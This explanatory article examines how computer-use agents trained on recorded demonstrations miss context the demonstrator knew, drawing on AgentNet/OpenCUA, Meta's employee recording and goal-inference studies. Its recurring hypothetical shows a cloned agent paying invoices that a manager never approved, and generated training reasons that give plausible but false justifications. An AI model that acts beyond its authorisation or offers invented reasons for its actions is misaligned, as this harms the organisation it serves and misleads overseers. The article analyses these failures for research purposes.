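# Inferring intent from computer-use demonstrations when the demonstrator knew more than the recording shows

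## What a recording of computer work contains and what it leaves out

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the same interface a person would use. It receives screenshots and outputs clicks, keystrokes and scrolls. Much software can be operated only through this interface. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives the examples of legacy systems in finance and healthcare and closed-source programs that other software cannot call directly. Developers rely heavily on recordings of people doing computer work to train these agents.

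People at work act on information that their screens don't show. A bookkeeper might be acting on a phone call she just finished, a past quarrel with a supplier, or an unwritten office rule. A recording of the session captures her clicks but none of these reasons. An agent trained on many such recordings will click in much the same way, but it is unclear which goal its clicks serve.

The agents are already good enough for this to matter in ordinary offices. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. That score, from OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that run without internet access. The same model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which tests multi-step professional workflows. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November and scored 5.2 points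 higher at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). But when Epoch AI, a research organisation, gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, none met the standard it sets for an employee, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Those tasks were not limited to work done through a screen.

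### What a trace stores

The stored record of a demonstration is called a trace. *UI-Mate* (Tencent Hy Frontier Team, 2026), a report on an open-weight agent, describes a typical trace, which contains every mouse and keyboard action and a screenshot before and after each. An action entry consists of a type, such as click or scroll, and arguments, such as coordinates or typed text. The trace usually begins with a one-line instruction.

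A trace may not show whether the task succeeded, so *UI-Mate* uses a separate program to check the final state of the machine. Human recordings also lack the person's reasoning. The instruction leaves out most of the local conventions that shaped the work, such as which template to use, how to name the file, and where to put it. Users skip these details because writing them all down can take as much effort as doing the task.

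Hidden context is information that influenced the demonstrator's actions but that the agent does not observe, such as a phone call or a naming convention it has no way to see. Intent is the outcome the demonstrator was trying to bring about, including the conditions under which they would have acted differently. Most of the difficulty in inferring intent comes from those conditions.

### How developers use traces

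The commonest use is training. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, and behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's recorded action from the recorded observation. If $h$ stands for everything the agent has to go on at some step (the instruction, the earlier steps, the current screenshot) and $a$ for the recorded action, training adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to make this loss small:

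$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\right]$$

The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on what the person did. *UI-Mate* first trains with a version of this loss on successful runs by other agents and repaired human recordings. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries tasks itself and training reinforces behavior that scores well.

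Recording volunteers is slow and expensive. The web already holds millions of tutorial videos, but they have no log of clicks. In *Watch and Learn*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) recover the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, which takes two consecutive screens and infers the action that led from one to the other. They trained it on more than 600,000 screen changes produced by an automated browser, where the true action was on file, and then ran it on 53,125 tutorials for 69 applications. On test data, it got both the type of action and its details right 91.7% of the time. The accuracy of the labels affects whether training on them helps. Training an existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on these labels raised its success on OSWorld-Verified, an older set of 369 desktop tasks, from 27.3% to 31.1%, while labels from an earlier method, applied to the same videos, lowered it to 23.8%.

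In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to infer 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos, and noted that the steps showed what happened on screen but not why. So they had a language model, GPT-5 Medium, write a short "inner monologue" for every step, based on the action, the screens before and after it, and a transcript of anything the narrator said within about a minute either side. With this data added, a small model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 9.3% to 15.8%.

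Narration helps because a tutor may explain aloud something the screen doesn't show. Without it, the language model has only the screens and clicks, so the intent it writes down is a guess. If a payment depended on a phone call, the model would presumably write that the invoice was due, and the agent would then train on a fluent but wrong explanation.

Traces can also help without training, as worked examples that the agent receives along with its task. Song and colleagues tried this with general-purpose models and got modest gains, for instance from 21.8% to 24.3% for OpenAI's o3. They also varied what the examples contained. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.0% without examples, 18.4% with screens alone, 20.1% with screens and actions, and 22.0% with screens, actions and machine-written reasons.

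*UI-Mate* converts a recording into a list of subtasks, each with a goal, a test for completion and a description of the actions without screen coordinates. The agent treats the list as advice and follows the live screen when the two disagree. On 33 office tasks, one demonstration of the same task raised the rate of complete success from 17.2% to 35.4%. On 30 tasks selected because the agent had failed them unaided, the average score rose from 40.3% to 65.8%, though scores fell on four of them. In one game-building task, the unaided agent found the right bullet file but attached it to one copy of the character instead of changing the reusable template behind all the copies. The two operations look nearly identical on screen, but with the demonstration, the agent opened the template.

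A trace can therefore convey unwritten procedure, which is useful, but that doesn't mean it can reveal the demonstrator's unrecorded reasons. The demonstrator in the 33 office tasks was a stronger agent working from the same kind of screen, so its choices didn't depend on off-screen information such as a phone call. The Tencent team has also collected 45 human demonstrations of related tasks but has left their systematic evaluation to future work.

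### The clerk and the invoice

Some notation makes the problem exact. Hu and colleagues describe the agent's position as a partially observable Markov decision process. The computer has a true state, including files, databases and network conditions; the agent receives only a partial observation of it, such as a screenshot, and chooses from the history of what it has observed and done. This covers an agent with a limited view. Learning from a demonstrator brings in a second party with a better view, and a contextual decision process can represent both:

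1. Before the task starts, chance draws a context $c$ with probability $p(c)$.
2. At step $t$ the demonstrator sees the screen $o_t$, knows $c$, and takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_D(a_t \mid o_t, c)$.
3. The computer shows the next screen, which may or may not depend on $c$.
4. The trace keeps the screens and the actions. It does not keep $c$.

The agent must choose each action using only $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t)$, the screens and actions so far. Once the agent is in use, those actions are its own. This is close to normal practice. For example, Song and colleagues gave their agents only the current screen and the history of executed actions.

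With unlimited recordings, the cloning loss is smallest when the policy matches the demonstrator's frequencies exactly. That gives

$$\pi_{BC}(a \mid h_t) = \sum_c p(c \mid h_t)\,\pi_D(a \mid o_t, c)$$

For a given history, the clone averages what the demonstrator would have done in each possible context, weighting each context by how often it occurred with that history in the recordings.

Suppose a clerk pays a supplier's invoice only if a manager has approved it by phone. Managers approve 80% of invoices. Whether or not an invoice is approved, the screen shows the same form and two buttons, Pay and Hold. In 1,000 recordings, the clerk presses Pay 800 times and Hold 200 times. A policy that pays with probability $q$ has an average loss of $-0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.8$. The best clone therefore assigns Pay a probability of 80% on every invoice, whatever the manager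 said.

What happens next depends on how the agent turns probabilities into actions. It can sample, pressing Pay four times in five at random, or it can always take the likeliest action. On 1,000 new invoices the expected results are:

| | Approved invoices paid (of 800) | Unapproved invoices paid (of 200) | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone that samples | 640 | 160 | 320 |
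| Clone that takes the likeliest action | 800 | 200 | 200 |

The sampling clone pays 80% of the unapproved invoices, and the clone that always takes the most likely action pays all of them. The sampling clone also pays 80% of invoices overall, just as the clerk does, so an auditor with both sets of recordings but no phone log could not tell the clone from the clerk. The other clone makes fewer mistakes, but all of them are unauthorised payments. More recordings would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

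Reinforcement learning does not automatically fix this. It needs a reward function, which gives a numerical score to each action or outcome, and for the clerk the value of pressing Pay depends on $c$. *UI-Mate* computes its reward with programs that return 1 for success and 0 for failure. A program that only checks for a completed payment would return 1 for an unauthorised one. Such programs are hard to write correctly even when no phone calls are involved. When the team had a language model audit a batch that had passed automatic consistency checks, roughly 18% still did not match their instructions.

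### Whether the context ever turns up

The clerk example is deliberately pessimistic. In real offices, an agent can sometimes find the missing fact, and how much it can do depends on where and when the fact appears.

A fact the clerk learned from a manager's call may also be visible somewhere on screen. The manager might confirm each call with an email, or the accounting system might have an approval field two menus down. An agent could then find the fact by looking for it. It may not learn to look from the recordings, though, because a clerk who took the call has no need to open the email. *UI-Mate* includes a visa application in which everything needed was in the supporting documents. The unaided agent enlarged a document without scrolling to the fields that mattered, and submitted a certificate for \$12,000 where the form required \$18,000. It scored 24.5%, compared with 99.5% when it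 had a demonstration that included finding and cross-checking the figures.

Consequences may also reveal the missing context later. If the bank returns unapproved payments the next morning, an agent that keeps its history can work out what the manager had decided. It can then do better on the next invoice if approvals follow a pattern, perhaps by supplier. The agent learns this in time to undo a mistake only if the payment was reversible. The clerk never pays without approval, so no training recording shows a returned payment, and the agent first sees one after causing it.

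In the remaining case, nothing the agent observes depends on the context. The call leaves no trace, and any complaint goes to someone else months later. Then $p(c \mid h_t) = p(c)$ at every step, and any policy confined to Pay and Hold must pay approved and unapproved invoices at the same rate. A rate of zero prevents unauthorised payments but leaves every approved invoice unpaid, while any higher rate lets some unauthorised payments through. Better analysis of the screenshots can't solve this, so the agent needs a new source of information, such as a question to the manager.

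### Low error and the wrong goal

Developers can measure a clone by the share of recorded actions it predicts correctly. Lu and colleagues report 69.3% of steps on a benchmark that accepts several valid actions at each step. Because this figure is an average over steps, a clone can score well and still get wrong a single step on which the demonstrator's intent depends.

The videos that Lu and colleagues processed yielded 39 steps each on average. Suppose paying an invoice takes 40 steps, 39 of them routine, such as opening the program, finding the supplier and copying the amount, and one a choice between Pay and Hold. If the manager refuses one invoice in five, a model trained to imitate the recordings can predict every routine step correctly, always predict Pay, and be right on 99.5% of all steps while paying every invoice the manager refused.

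A low error can also come from mistimed screenshots. A screenshot taken a moment too late may show the cursor already on the button the person is about to press. *UI-Mate* describes this fault in human recordings and repairs it by substituting an earlier frame. Without the repair, a policy could predict clicks very well by finding the cursor, but this wouldn't help in use, when the cursor would be wherever the agent's last action had left it.

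Even perfect prediction of the clerk's actions would not be enough to identify the clerk's rule, which is to pay an invoice if the manager approves it. Suppose all the recordings come from a month in which the managers approved every invoice, so every recording ends in Pay. A policy that pays every invoice would make no errors on these recordings or on held-out recordings from the same month, and neither would the clerk's rule. The two differ only when a manager turns down an invoice, which never happened that month.

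## AgentNet: turning recorded tasks into a trained agent

AgentNet is a public collection of 22,625 recorded computer tasks. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how they made it and trained agents on it. They also released the recording tool, the processing code and the agents. Most leading developers keep these details private, so AgentNet is one of the few cases where an outsider can follow a person's click from the recording to the trained agent and see where the reasons for it are lost.

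### Recording the tasks

The recording tool runs in the background on the annotator's own computer. It saves screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a text description of on-screen elements that programs provide for tools such as screen readers.

About 630 people made recordings, including students, employees of annotation companies and recruits from Prolific, a crowd-work platform. Wang and colleagues gave them a list of some 200 popular applications and websites but let them choose their own tasks, because people know different programs. Annotators short of ideas could take them from YouTube tutorials. The team asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five, and the average was 18.6 steps.

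After finishing a task, the annotator reviewed the recording and wrote an instruction stating the task's overall goal. In one published example, the agent must open a particular document, find the first word of the second paragraph, look it up on Wikipedia and add the description as a footnote. Reviewers then graded each task on the clarity of its goal, its complexity and how much variety it added. They didn't require flawless performances, since an agent can learn from a person correcting a mistake.

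### From raw events to steps

A single task can produce thousands of low-level events, because the computer logs every small mouse movement. A set of rules compresses these events into actions. A mouse movement keeps only its start and end points, a run of scrolling in one direction becomes one scroll, consecutive keystrokes become a string of text, and Ctrl+C becomes a single hotkey. About 60% of the resulting actions are clicks.

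This compression discards timing. A clerk who stops for four minutes to take a call and then presses Pay produces the same steps as one who presses it straight away. The agent has a command for waiting, but the team's breakdown of recorded actions contains no waits. The original video still shows the pause, which would be one of the few on-screen signs that something had happened off screen.

Each action then needs a screenshot showing what the person saw when choosing it. The frame at the moment of the click won't do, because the cursor is already on the button and gives the answer away, the same fault that *UI-Mate* repairs in its recordings. (A driving experiment found much the same fault in a learner that braked when it saw the car's own brake light.)

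Wang and colleagues avoid the leak by going back to before the mouse starts moving towards its target, then searching backwards for the last visually distinct frame. In *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with a newer collection of about 10,000 recorded tasks in 87 desktop applications. To test agents on it, they used the frame halfway between the previous action and the current one. If a click followed a recorded mouse movement, they used the frame chosen for the movement instead.

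Stepping back to an earlier screenshot has a small drawback. A notification might appear while the person's hand is already moving and change what they do next. The earlier screenshot doesn't show that notification, so the processing hides context that the original video showed. This is probably rare, and much less harmful than leaving the answer in the screenshot.

### Adding the missing reasons

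An agent trained directly on the screenshots and actions from about 27,000 recordings, some of them unreleased, completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark later corrected and renamed OSWorld-Verified. Wang and colleagues concluded that the agent also needed written reasoning. The annotators had not supplied any, so the team had a language model write it.

The reasoning for each step has up to three parts: an observation describing the screen, a thought that reviews progress and plans the next move, and a short description of the action. Three components, all running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produce and check this material:

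| Component | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | The task goal, earlier actions, reflections on earlier steps, screenshots, and the code for the recorded action, plus a red mark where the person clicked and an enlarged image of that spot | The observation, thought and action description |
| Reflector | Screenshots from before and after the action, the action's code, and the generated reasoning | A judgement on whether the step was correct and needed, with an explanation |
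| Summarizer | The annotator's stated goal and, presumably, the recorded steps, since it scores them | A more precise goal, and scores for difficulty, efficiency and how well the steps fit the goal |

If the reflector flags a step as wrong or redundant, it generates an explanation, and training skips that step. The explanation can still inform the reasoning for later steps, so an agent can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. The whole process cost about 60 cents per task.

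At the fifth step of the footnote task, the annotator clicks on a Google search box that still contains the word "gpt". The generated thought includes a summary of the steps so far, an explanation that the old text must be removed, and a plan to type "Travelers Wikipedia" in its place. It also describes the click as the most efficient next action. But two steps earlier the annotator had copied the word "Travelers", presumably to paste it, and the thought mentions the copying. The mismatch does no harm, because either plan starts with the same click, but it shows that the generator wrote the plan in the training data and the annotator may have had a different one.

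### How much the reasoning helped

The closest comparison for the 4.4% figure appears to be the 18.5% that a 7-billion-parameter model reached after training on a similar number of recordings with reasoning attached. Its training also included general text and other material, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

Wang and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a method to see what it contributes. Trained on 17,000 recordings, the agent succeeded on 15.3% of OSWorld tasks with long reasoning that included reflections, compared with 11.5% with the shorter reasoning of an earlier method. In another test, the success rate was 18.5% after training on a mixture of formats (action descriptions alone, with thoughts, and with both thoughts and observations), compared with 13.1% after training only on action descriptions with thoughts.

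The team also varied what the agent wrote while working. It scored 16.9% when it wrote only a description of the action, 18.5% when it wrote a thought first, and 17.6% when it described the screen as well. These scores differ by only a handful of tasks, and the benchmark is noisy. A version of the agent that solved about 20% of tasks in one run solved nearly 39% at least once in 16 runs, even with no deliberate randomness in its choices. The team traced the variation partly to trivial differences such as the system date. The comparison of long and short reasoning is somewhat more convincing, but that difference is still only about 14 tasks.

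Wang and colleagues suspect that the reflections help by making the agent better at correcting itself. In one of their examples, the agent has to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It clicks Sign In, explaining that signing in is "a necessary step". When the login page appears, it goes back and writes that signing in wasn't necessary. It then finds the right menu and completes the task. The reasoning was useful even though the first reason was false, so a higher success rate doesn't show whether the reasons in the training data were the annotators' own.

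The project's best-known result, 45.0% on OSWorld-Verified, came from a later agent, OpenCUA-72B. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, dates the result to 1 October 2025. The agent started from a much larger model and was trained on more human recordings, plus 8,000 runs by another AI system. The rise from 4.4% to 45.0% therefore reflects several changes.

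Scores have since risen far above that. By 7 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% working through the screen alone, and a system that could also run code had reached 90.2%. OSWorld 2.0 is a separate, much harder test whose tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists 32.0% as the best rate of full completion on that test.

### Reasons written without the context

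The generator's input includes which button the person pressed and what was on the screen, but not what the person knew. The implications for hidden context are inferred from the pipeline's design, since Wang and colleagues did not test them.

A clerk might pay an invoice only after a manager approves it by phone. If the clerk clicked Pay, the generator would probably write that the payment was due. If the clerk clicked Hold, the generator would have to base its explanation on a screen that looked the same, perhaps writing that the amount needed checking. Both explanations would sound sensible but leave out the manager.

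Better writing can't solve this. Let $r$ be the reasoning for a step, and suppose the agent writes $r$ first and then acts. If it has matched its training data perfectly, the probability that it takes action $a$ after history $h_t$ is

$$\sum_r p(r \mid h_t)\,p(a \mid h_t, r) = p(a \mid h_t)$$

The right-hand side is how often the demonstrator took that action after the same history, which is also what a clone without reasoning learns. For the clerk, that is still Pay 80% of the time. The agent would write a reason for paying that often and a reason for holding the rest of the time, regardless of what the manager had decided.

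Real agents are trained on limited data and don't fit it perfectly, so reasoning can help. It can break a task into familiar parts or direct attention to a detail on the screen, but it can't supply a fact that neither the screen nor the history contains.

True reasons alone wouldn't correct the payments either. An agent imitating them would write "the manager approved this by phone" on four invoices out of five, without having heard from any manager. But with true reasons, the clerk's rule would at least be in the data, where a developer could find it and make the agent ask for approval. With invented reasons, the rule never appears, and a developer would find a plausible explanation instead.

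Dropping redundant steps could make matters worse. Suppose the clerk opens the staff directory, finds the manager's extension, closes the directory, makes the call and presses Pay. On screen, the lookup has no effect on the invoice, so the reflector could reasonably label it redundant. Training would then skip the only visible sign that the clerk had asked anyone. The reasoning for the next step might even describe the lookup as a mistake.

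### Checking the reasons

It is hard to say how often the generated reasons are wrong, because Wang and colleagues give no accuracy figure for them. They did check some of their other machine-made labels by hand. In a sample of 200 tasks, for example, a language model had assigned the right subject area more than 96% of the time.

The reflector compares the generated action description with the screenshot and the code, so it can catch an explanation that names the wrong button, but not one that gives a false reason for pressing the right button. A language model can also misread what the recording does show. In the team's privacy checks, the model sometimes marked a recording as highly sensitive because a password field was visible, although the annotator had left the field blank. Human reviewers could correct that error by looking at the recording, but they couldn't correct a mistaken account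 of the annotator's motive that way.

Nayak and colleagues use the OpenCUA method with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and acknowledge that raw recordings capture what a user did but not why. Their version produces an average of 497 words per step, about 194 of them reasoning, but the model generates the extra text from the same recorded screens and clicks. Their human evaluation of 576 steps judged the actions that OpenCUA-32B predicted for their tasks, not the accuracy of the written reasons. The agent chose the right kind of action 85.9% of the time, and when it had to point at something on the screen, it hit the right target 52.4% of the time.

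A direct test would take fairly little extra work. Annotators already review their recordings before submitting them, so they could also explain why they took a few selected steps. Researchers could then compare these explanations with the generated ones. People sometimes misremember their own reasons, but annotators would at least remember influences outside the recording, such as a phone call.

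### Writing the reason before the action

In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) combined reasons written after the fact with reasons written before an action. They built an agent, PC Agent-E, from only 312 recordings, which two people made in one day.

The first stage, "thought completion", resembles the OpenCUA generator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet receives the task description, the current screenshot, the earlier actions with the thoughts already written for them, and the action the person chose. It is instructed to recreate the thinking behind that action as if in real time, without hindsight. This instruction mostly affects the style, since the model is still writing a thought to fit an action it has been given.

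In the second stage, the same model receives the task, the screen and the history, but not the person's next action. It proposes its own thought and action nine times for every recorded step. Nobody carries out these proposals, but they become training examples alongside the human example. Here the model does produce the thought before the action, using the same kind of information the trained agent will have.

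The second stage brought most of the improvement. The starting model completed 14.9% of 141 Windows tasks. Training on the human steps with reconstructed thoughts raised the completion rate to about 17%, a relative gain of 15%, and adding the nine alternatives raised it to 36.0%. The larger training set had ten times as many examples, so this comparison can't show how much the order of thought and action mattered.

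When context is hidden, though, the alternatives have a drawback that He and colleagues don't examine. Nine out of ten examples at each step now show what Claude would do based on the screen. If the clerk held a normal-looking invoice because the manager had refused it, most of the alternatives would probably be to pay. In the clerk's 1,000 recordings, 20% of the decisions are Hold. If all the alternatives were Pay, that share would fall to 2%. The method therefore dilutes actions that seem odd from the screen, which may be the best evidence that the person knew something else.

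### How much the task description supplies

Wang and colleagues could fairly reply that AgentNet contains few cases like the clerk's. The annotators chose their own tasks, wrote down their goals and had no manager to call. Reviewers checked that the goals were clear, and the summarizer made vague ones more precise. The other two projects also had task descriptions. In the project by He and colleagues, annotators could revise the description after finishing so that it matched what they had done. The average task in the CUA-Suite recordings takes only about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to consult anyone off screen.

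Some evidence supports this reply. Wang and colleagues set aside 100 AgentNet tasks as a test in which an agent must predict each action from the description, the screen and the history. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which had not trained on AgentNet, got 73.1% of the actions right and ended the task at the correct step 80% of the time. Most of what the annotators did must therefore follow from recorded information. The 73.1% figure probably overstates how often this holds across the whole collection, because the team had refined the test tasks' goals by hand, removed redundant actions and accepted several valid answers at many steps.

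So hidden context is probably a minor problem within AgentNet itself. But a description usually states the outcome someone wants and leaves out the conditions under which they would want something else, as when "Pay the March invoice" omits "if the manager agrees". Revising descriptions afterwards can also hide a mistake. An annotator who saves a file in the wrong folder might change the description to name that folder. The example is then consistent and good for teaching an agent to save files, but it no longer shows what the annotator set out to do.

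The same curation makes AgentNet less representative of office work. Its consent form forbids recording private or sensitive information, and reviewers reject tasks that contain it. These rules are sensible, but they exclude much of the work with payrolls, patient records and personal messages, where decisions often depend on what the employee knows about the people involved.

Those cases would return if companies recorded their own staff. In VentureBeat's *OpenCUA's open source computer-use agents rival proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic*, Wang suggests that firms record their internal workflows and use the reflector and generator to produce the training data. Nobody would then have to write the reasoning by hand. But only the employees know about the phone calls and the unwritten rules, and if they leave a recorder running while they work, the generator may not even have a task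 description to start from.

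## Recordings with no stated task: can the goal be read from the clicks?

In April 2026, Meta began recording its US employees at work to train AI models. Its Model Capability Initiative put software on their computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, as Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Fortune*, citing Reuters. In LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said that agents need real examples of people clicking buttons and navigating dropdown menus.

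An agent can learn to use a dropdown menu without knowing why the person opened it. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expected recordings of Meta's employees to teach models more than this. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes leaked audio in which he told staff that models learn "from watching really smart people do things" and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. An employee's intelligence shows mainly in what they decide to do, and a recording may not contain the reasons for those decisions.

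According to published descriptions, the tool records inputs and screen content. None of the descriptions mentions employees writing down what they were trying to do, as AgentNet's annotators did. A developer who wanted to use these recordings to train an agent to follow instructions would first have to work out the tasks from the clicks.

Meta's recordings were richer than AgentNet's in one respect. Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that the tool drew on more than 200 apps and websites, and that Meta had told staff it would capture the contents of emails and direct messages sent to them. The recordings would therefore include a manager's refusal of an invoice if it was sent in a chat message, but not if it was given by phone.

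Privacy protections then removed some of this context. In early June, after protests from staff, Meta let employees pause the recorder for 30 minutes and let some of them request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). heise's *After protests* adds that Meta planned to summarise activities instead of recording the exact words people typed. These changes were sensible, but they may hide information that affects a decision. Someone in human resources might pause the recorder to read a medical letter, then restart it and approve a period of leave, so the recording would include the approval but not the letter.

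Later in June, Meta paused the whole programme after an engineer warned that its data had been open to anyone inside the company, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it used the data to train a model, and accounts conflict, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026). The programme therefore offers no trained agent to examine, so the best evidence on reading goals from clicks comes from smaller experiments.

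### Comparing a guess with the real goal

In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues at Google (2025) tested whether a user's goal can be inferred from a recording. They used recordings of people carrying out assigned tasks, which other researchers had made to train agents. A person or a model saw the screens and actions and had to write down the task. Most earlier work on recognising intent had started from text, such as search queries, and chosen a label from a fixed list.

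Free-text answers are hard to mark, because two descriptions can use different words for the same goal. The team's solution was a "satisfaction" relation. Goal $A$ satisfies goal $B$ if every reasonable way of fulfilling $A$ in that software also fulfils $B$. If $F(A)$ stands for the set of reasonable traces that fulfil $A$, then

$$A \text{ satisfies } B \iff F(A) \subseteq F(B)$$

Two descriptions of a goal match if achieving either one also achieves the other, and they match partially if this is true in only one direction. For example, "buy the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh" partially matches "buy a train ticket to Edinburgh", because a ticket to Edinburgh may not be the earliest one. Whether two descriptions match can also depend on the software. "Find a large dining table" matches "find a dining table for 10–12 people" on a site that classes tables of that size as large.

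A single trace usually belongs to $F(G)$ for many goals $G$. Someone who books a table at a sushi restaurant may have wanted that restaurant, any sushi restaurant, or any restaurant in the area. The trace rules out goals it doesn't fulfil, but it doesn't show which of the remaining goals the person had. Berkovitch and colleagues expected readers to pick the most likely goal based on the kinds of goal in the dataset.

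The web recordings came from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on popular websites, and the phone recordings from Android in the Zoo, a filtered part of a larger Android collection. Two language-processing practitioners who didn't know the datasets each wrote goals for 50 recordings from each. The team also marked 100 answers per dataset from each of two models by hand:

| Reader | Web: match | Web: partial match | Android: match | Android: partial match |
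|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 80% | 13% | 76% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 57% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 42% | 59% | 19% |

GPT-4 and Gemini are now several generations old, and current models would probably read the screens better. The kinds of error are more informative than the scores. In 78% to 88% of cases, the recording fulfilled the goal the model described, but the models often got the level of detail wrong. GPT-4 tended to be too general and Gemini too specific. One error confused watching the trailer of a top-rated film with watching the trailer for *The Dark Knight*. If that film tops the list today, both goals lead to the same click, but they may lead to different clicks next month.

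The two human readers matched each other on 81% of the web recordings and 94% of the Android ones. On Android, they agreed with each other much more often than with the true goal, so most of their mistakes there must have come from drawing the same sensible but wrong conclusion. If a developer with no record of the true goals had asked a second reader to check machine-written goals for these recordings, that check would have missed most of the errors.

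### The Wi-Fi that was already on

The Android mistakes had a common cause. In one example, the task was to turn Wi-Fi on, but the phone's Wi-Fi was already on. The recording therefore had no tap on the switch, and the readers inferred a more general task, such as showing the Wi-Fi settings. The reading was reasonable, because the two goals lead to different actions only when Wi-Fi is off:

| The person's goal | If Wi-Fi is off | If Wi-Fi is already on |
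|---|---|---|
| Turn Wi-Fi on | Open the settings and tap the switch | Open the settings and stop |
| See the Wi-Fi settings | Open the settings and stop | Open the settings and stop |

Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two goals, $G_1$ and $G_2$, after a reader has seen trace $\tau$:

$$\frac{P(G_1 \mid \tau)}{P(G_2 \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid G_1)}{P(\tau \mid G_2)} \cdot \frac{P(G_1)}{P(G_2)}$$

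When Wi-Fi is on, both goals produce the same trace, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the recording doesn't change the reader's odds. No number of recordings with Wi-Fi on would change them, but a recording of the same person with Wi-Fi off could show which goal they had.

The screen shows that Wi-Fi is on, and no phone call or office rule is hidden here. The recording lacks only what the person would have done if Wi-Fi had been off, but that is enough to mislead an agent. If the agent concludes that the goal was to show the settings, it will open them on a phone with no connection and stop there.

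*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from AndroidControl, another collection of phone tasks. The task was to delete all emails from a certain sender, but there were none, so nobody could tell from the recording that the person had meant to delete anything. Mind2Web contains fewer mismatches of this kind because its annotators checked that the recorded steps agreed with the task. Such checks make the test fairer, but they tend to remove cases where a person looked, found nothing to do and stopped.

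The clerk's phone approvals also make the goal hard to check. A recording that ends in Pay fulfils the clerk's goal only if the manager said yes. Berkovitch and colleagues' evaluators decide from the recording whether a goal was met. They couldn't do that here because the recording doesn't include the call. They could easily confirm "pay the invoice", but that goal leaves out the manager's approval.

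### Leaving out what the screen doesn't support

Cohen and colleagues wanted to infer a user's goal with models small enough to run on a phone, where recordings could stay private. In their method, one model summarises each interaction, using the steps immediately before and after it for context. A second model is trained to write a single goal from all the summaries.

The first model kept adding guesses about what the user wanted. When the team asked it to be concise, it dropped important details, and when they asked for the user's intent, it speculated too much. So they gave it a separate field for "speculative intent" and deleted whatever it wrote there. AgentNet's developers did nearly the reverse. They had a model write reasons for recorded actions and trained their agent on those reasons.

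The second model at first learned to invent details. The team had trained it on summaries paired with the original task descriptions, which contained facts that the summaries lacked, so training rewarded the model for adding facts without evidence. The team fixed this by having a language model remove the unsupported details from the training descriptions.

In this case, the missing facts had usually been on the screen, but the summaries left them out. Facts from outside the recording, such as a manager's approval by phone, would create the same problem. Trimming the descriptions would stop the model from inventing approvals but would also remove the only mention of the manager.

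Cohen and colleagues scored the results by breaking each goal into separate facts, such as a flight, its destination and its day, and counting how many the predicted and true goals shared. With their method, a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, beat Gemini 1.5 Pro on Mind2Web and roughly matched it on AndroidControl. Some of the earlier models' errors therefore came from reading the recordings poorly, which better methods can fix.

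Cohen and colleagues doubt that better reading of the recordings can remove all of the errors, because one trace can result from several motives. If a traveller booked a flight that was both the cheapest and the earliest, the recording doesn't show whether they chose it for its price or its departure time. The difference matters when an agent books the next trip, because the cheapest flight may now leave at midnight. They suggest that the human scores of 80% and 76% may be a practical upper bound.

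An agent can learn less than it seems to from goals that match the visible actions perfectly. Suppose a developer has a model write a goal for each of the clerk's 1,000 recordings. The model writes "pay this invoice" for the 800 that end in Pay and "put this invoice on hold" for the 200 that end in Hold. The developer then trains an agent on these goals and the recorded actions. Without a stated goal, the average cloning loss on the final choice can't fall below about 0.50. With the goals, it can fall to zero, because each goal includes the clerk's final choice.

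The agent would then follow either instruction reliably, which is useful. But the clerk's job was to find out which instruction applied. The agent has had no practice at that, so it still wouldn't know which one to follow if someone told it to process the day's invoices.

### Goals that people set for themselves

Both Google studies used assigned tasks, and Berkovitch and colleagues assumed that every recording showed a success. In real work, people abandon tasks, change their minds and answer messages halfway through, so a reader may have to work out where one task ends and another begins. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to these conditions.

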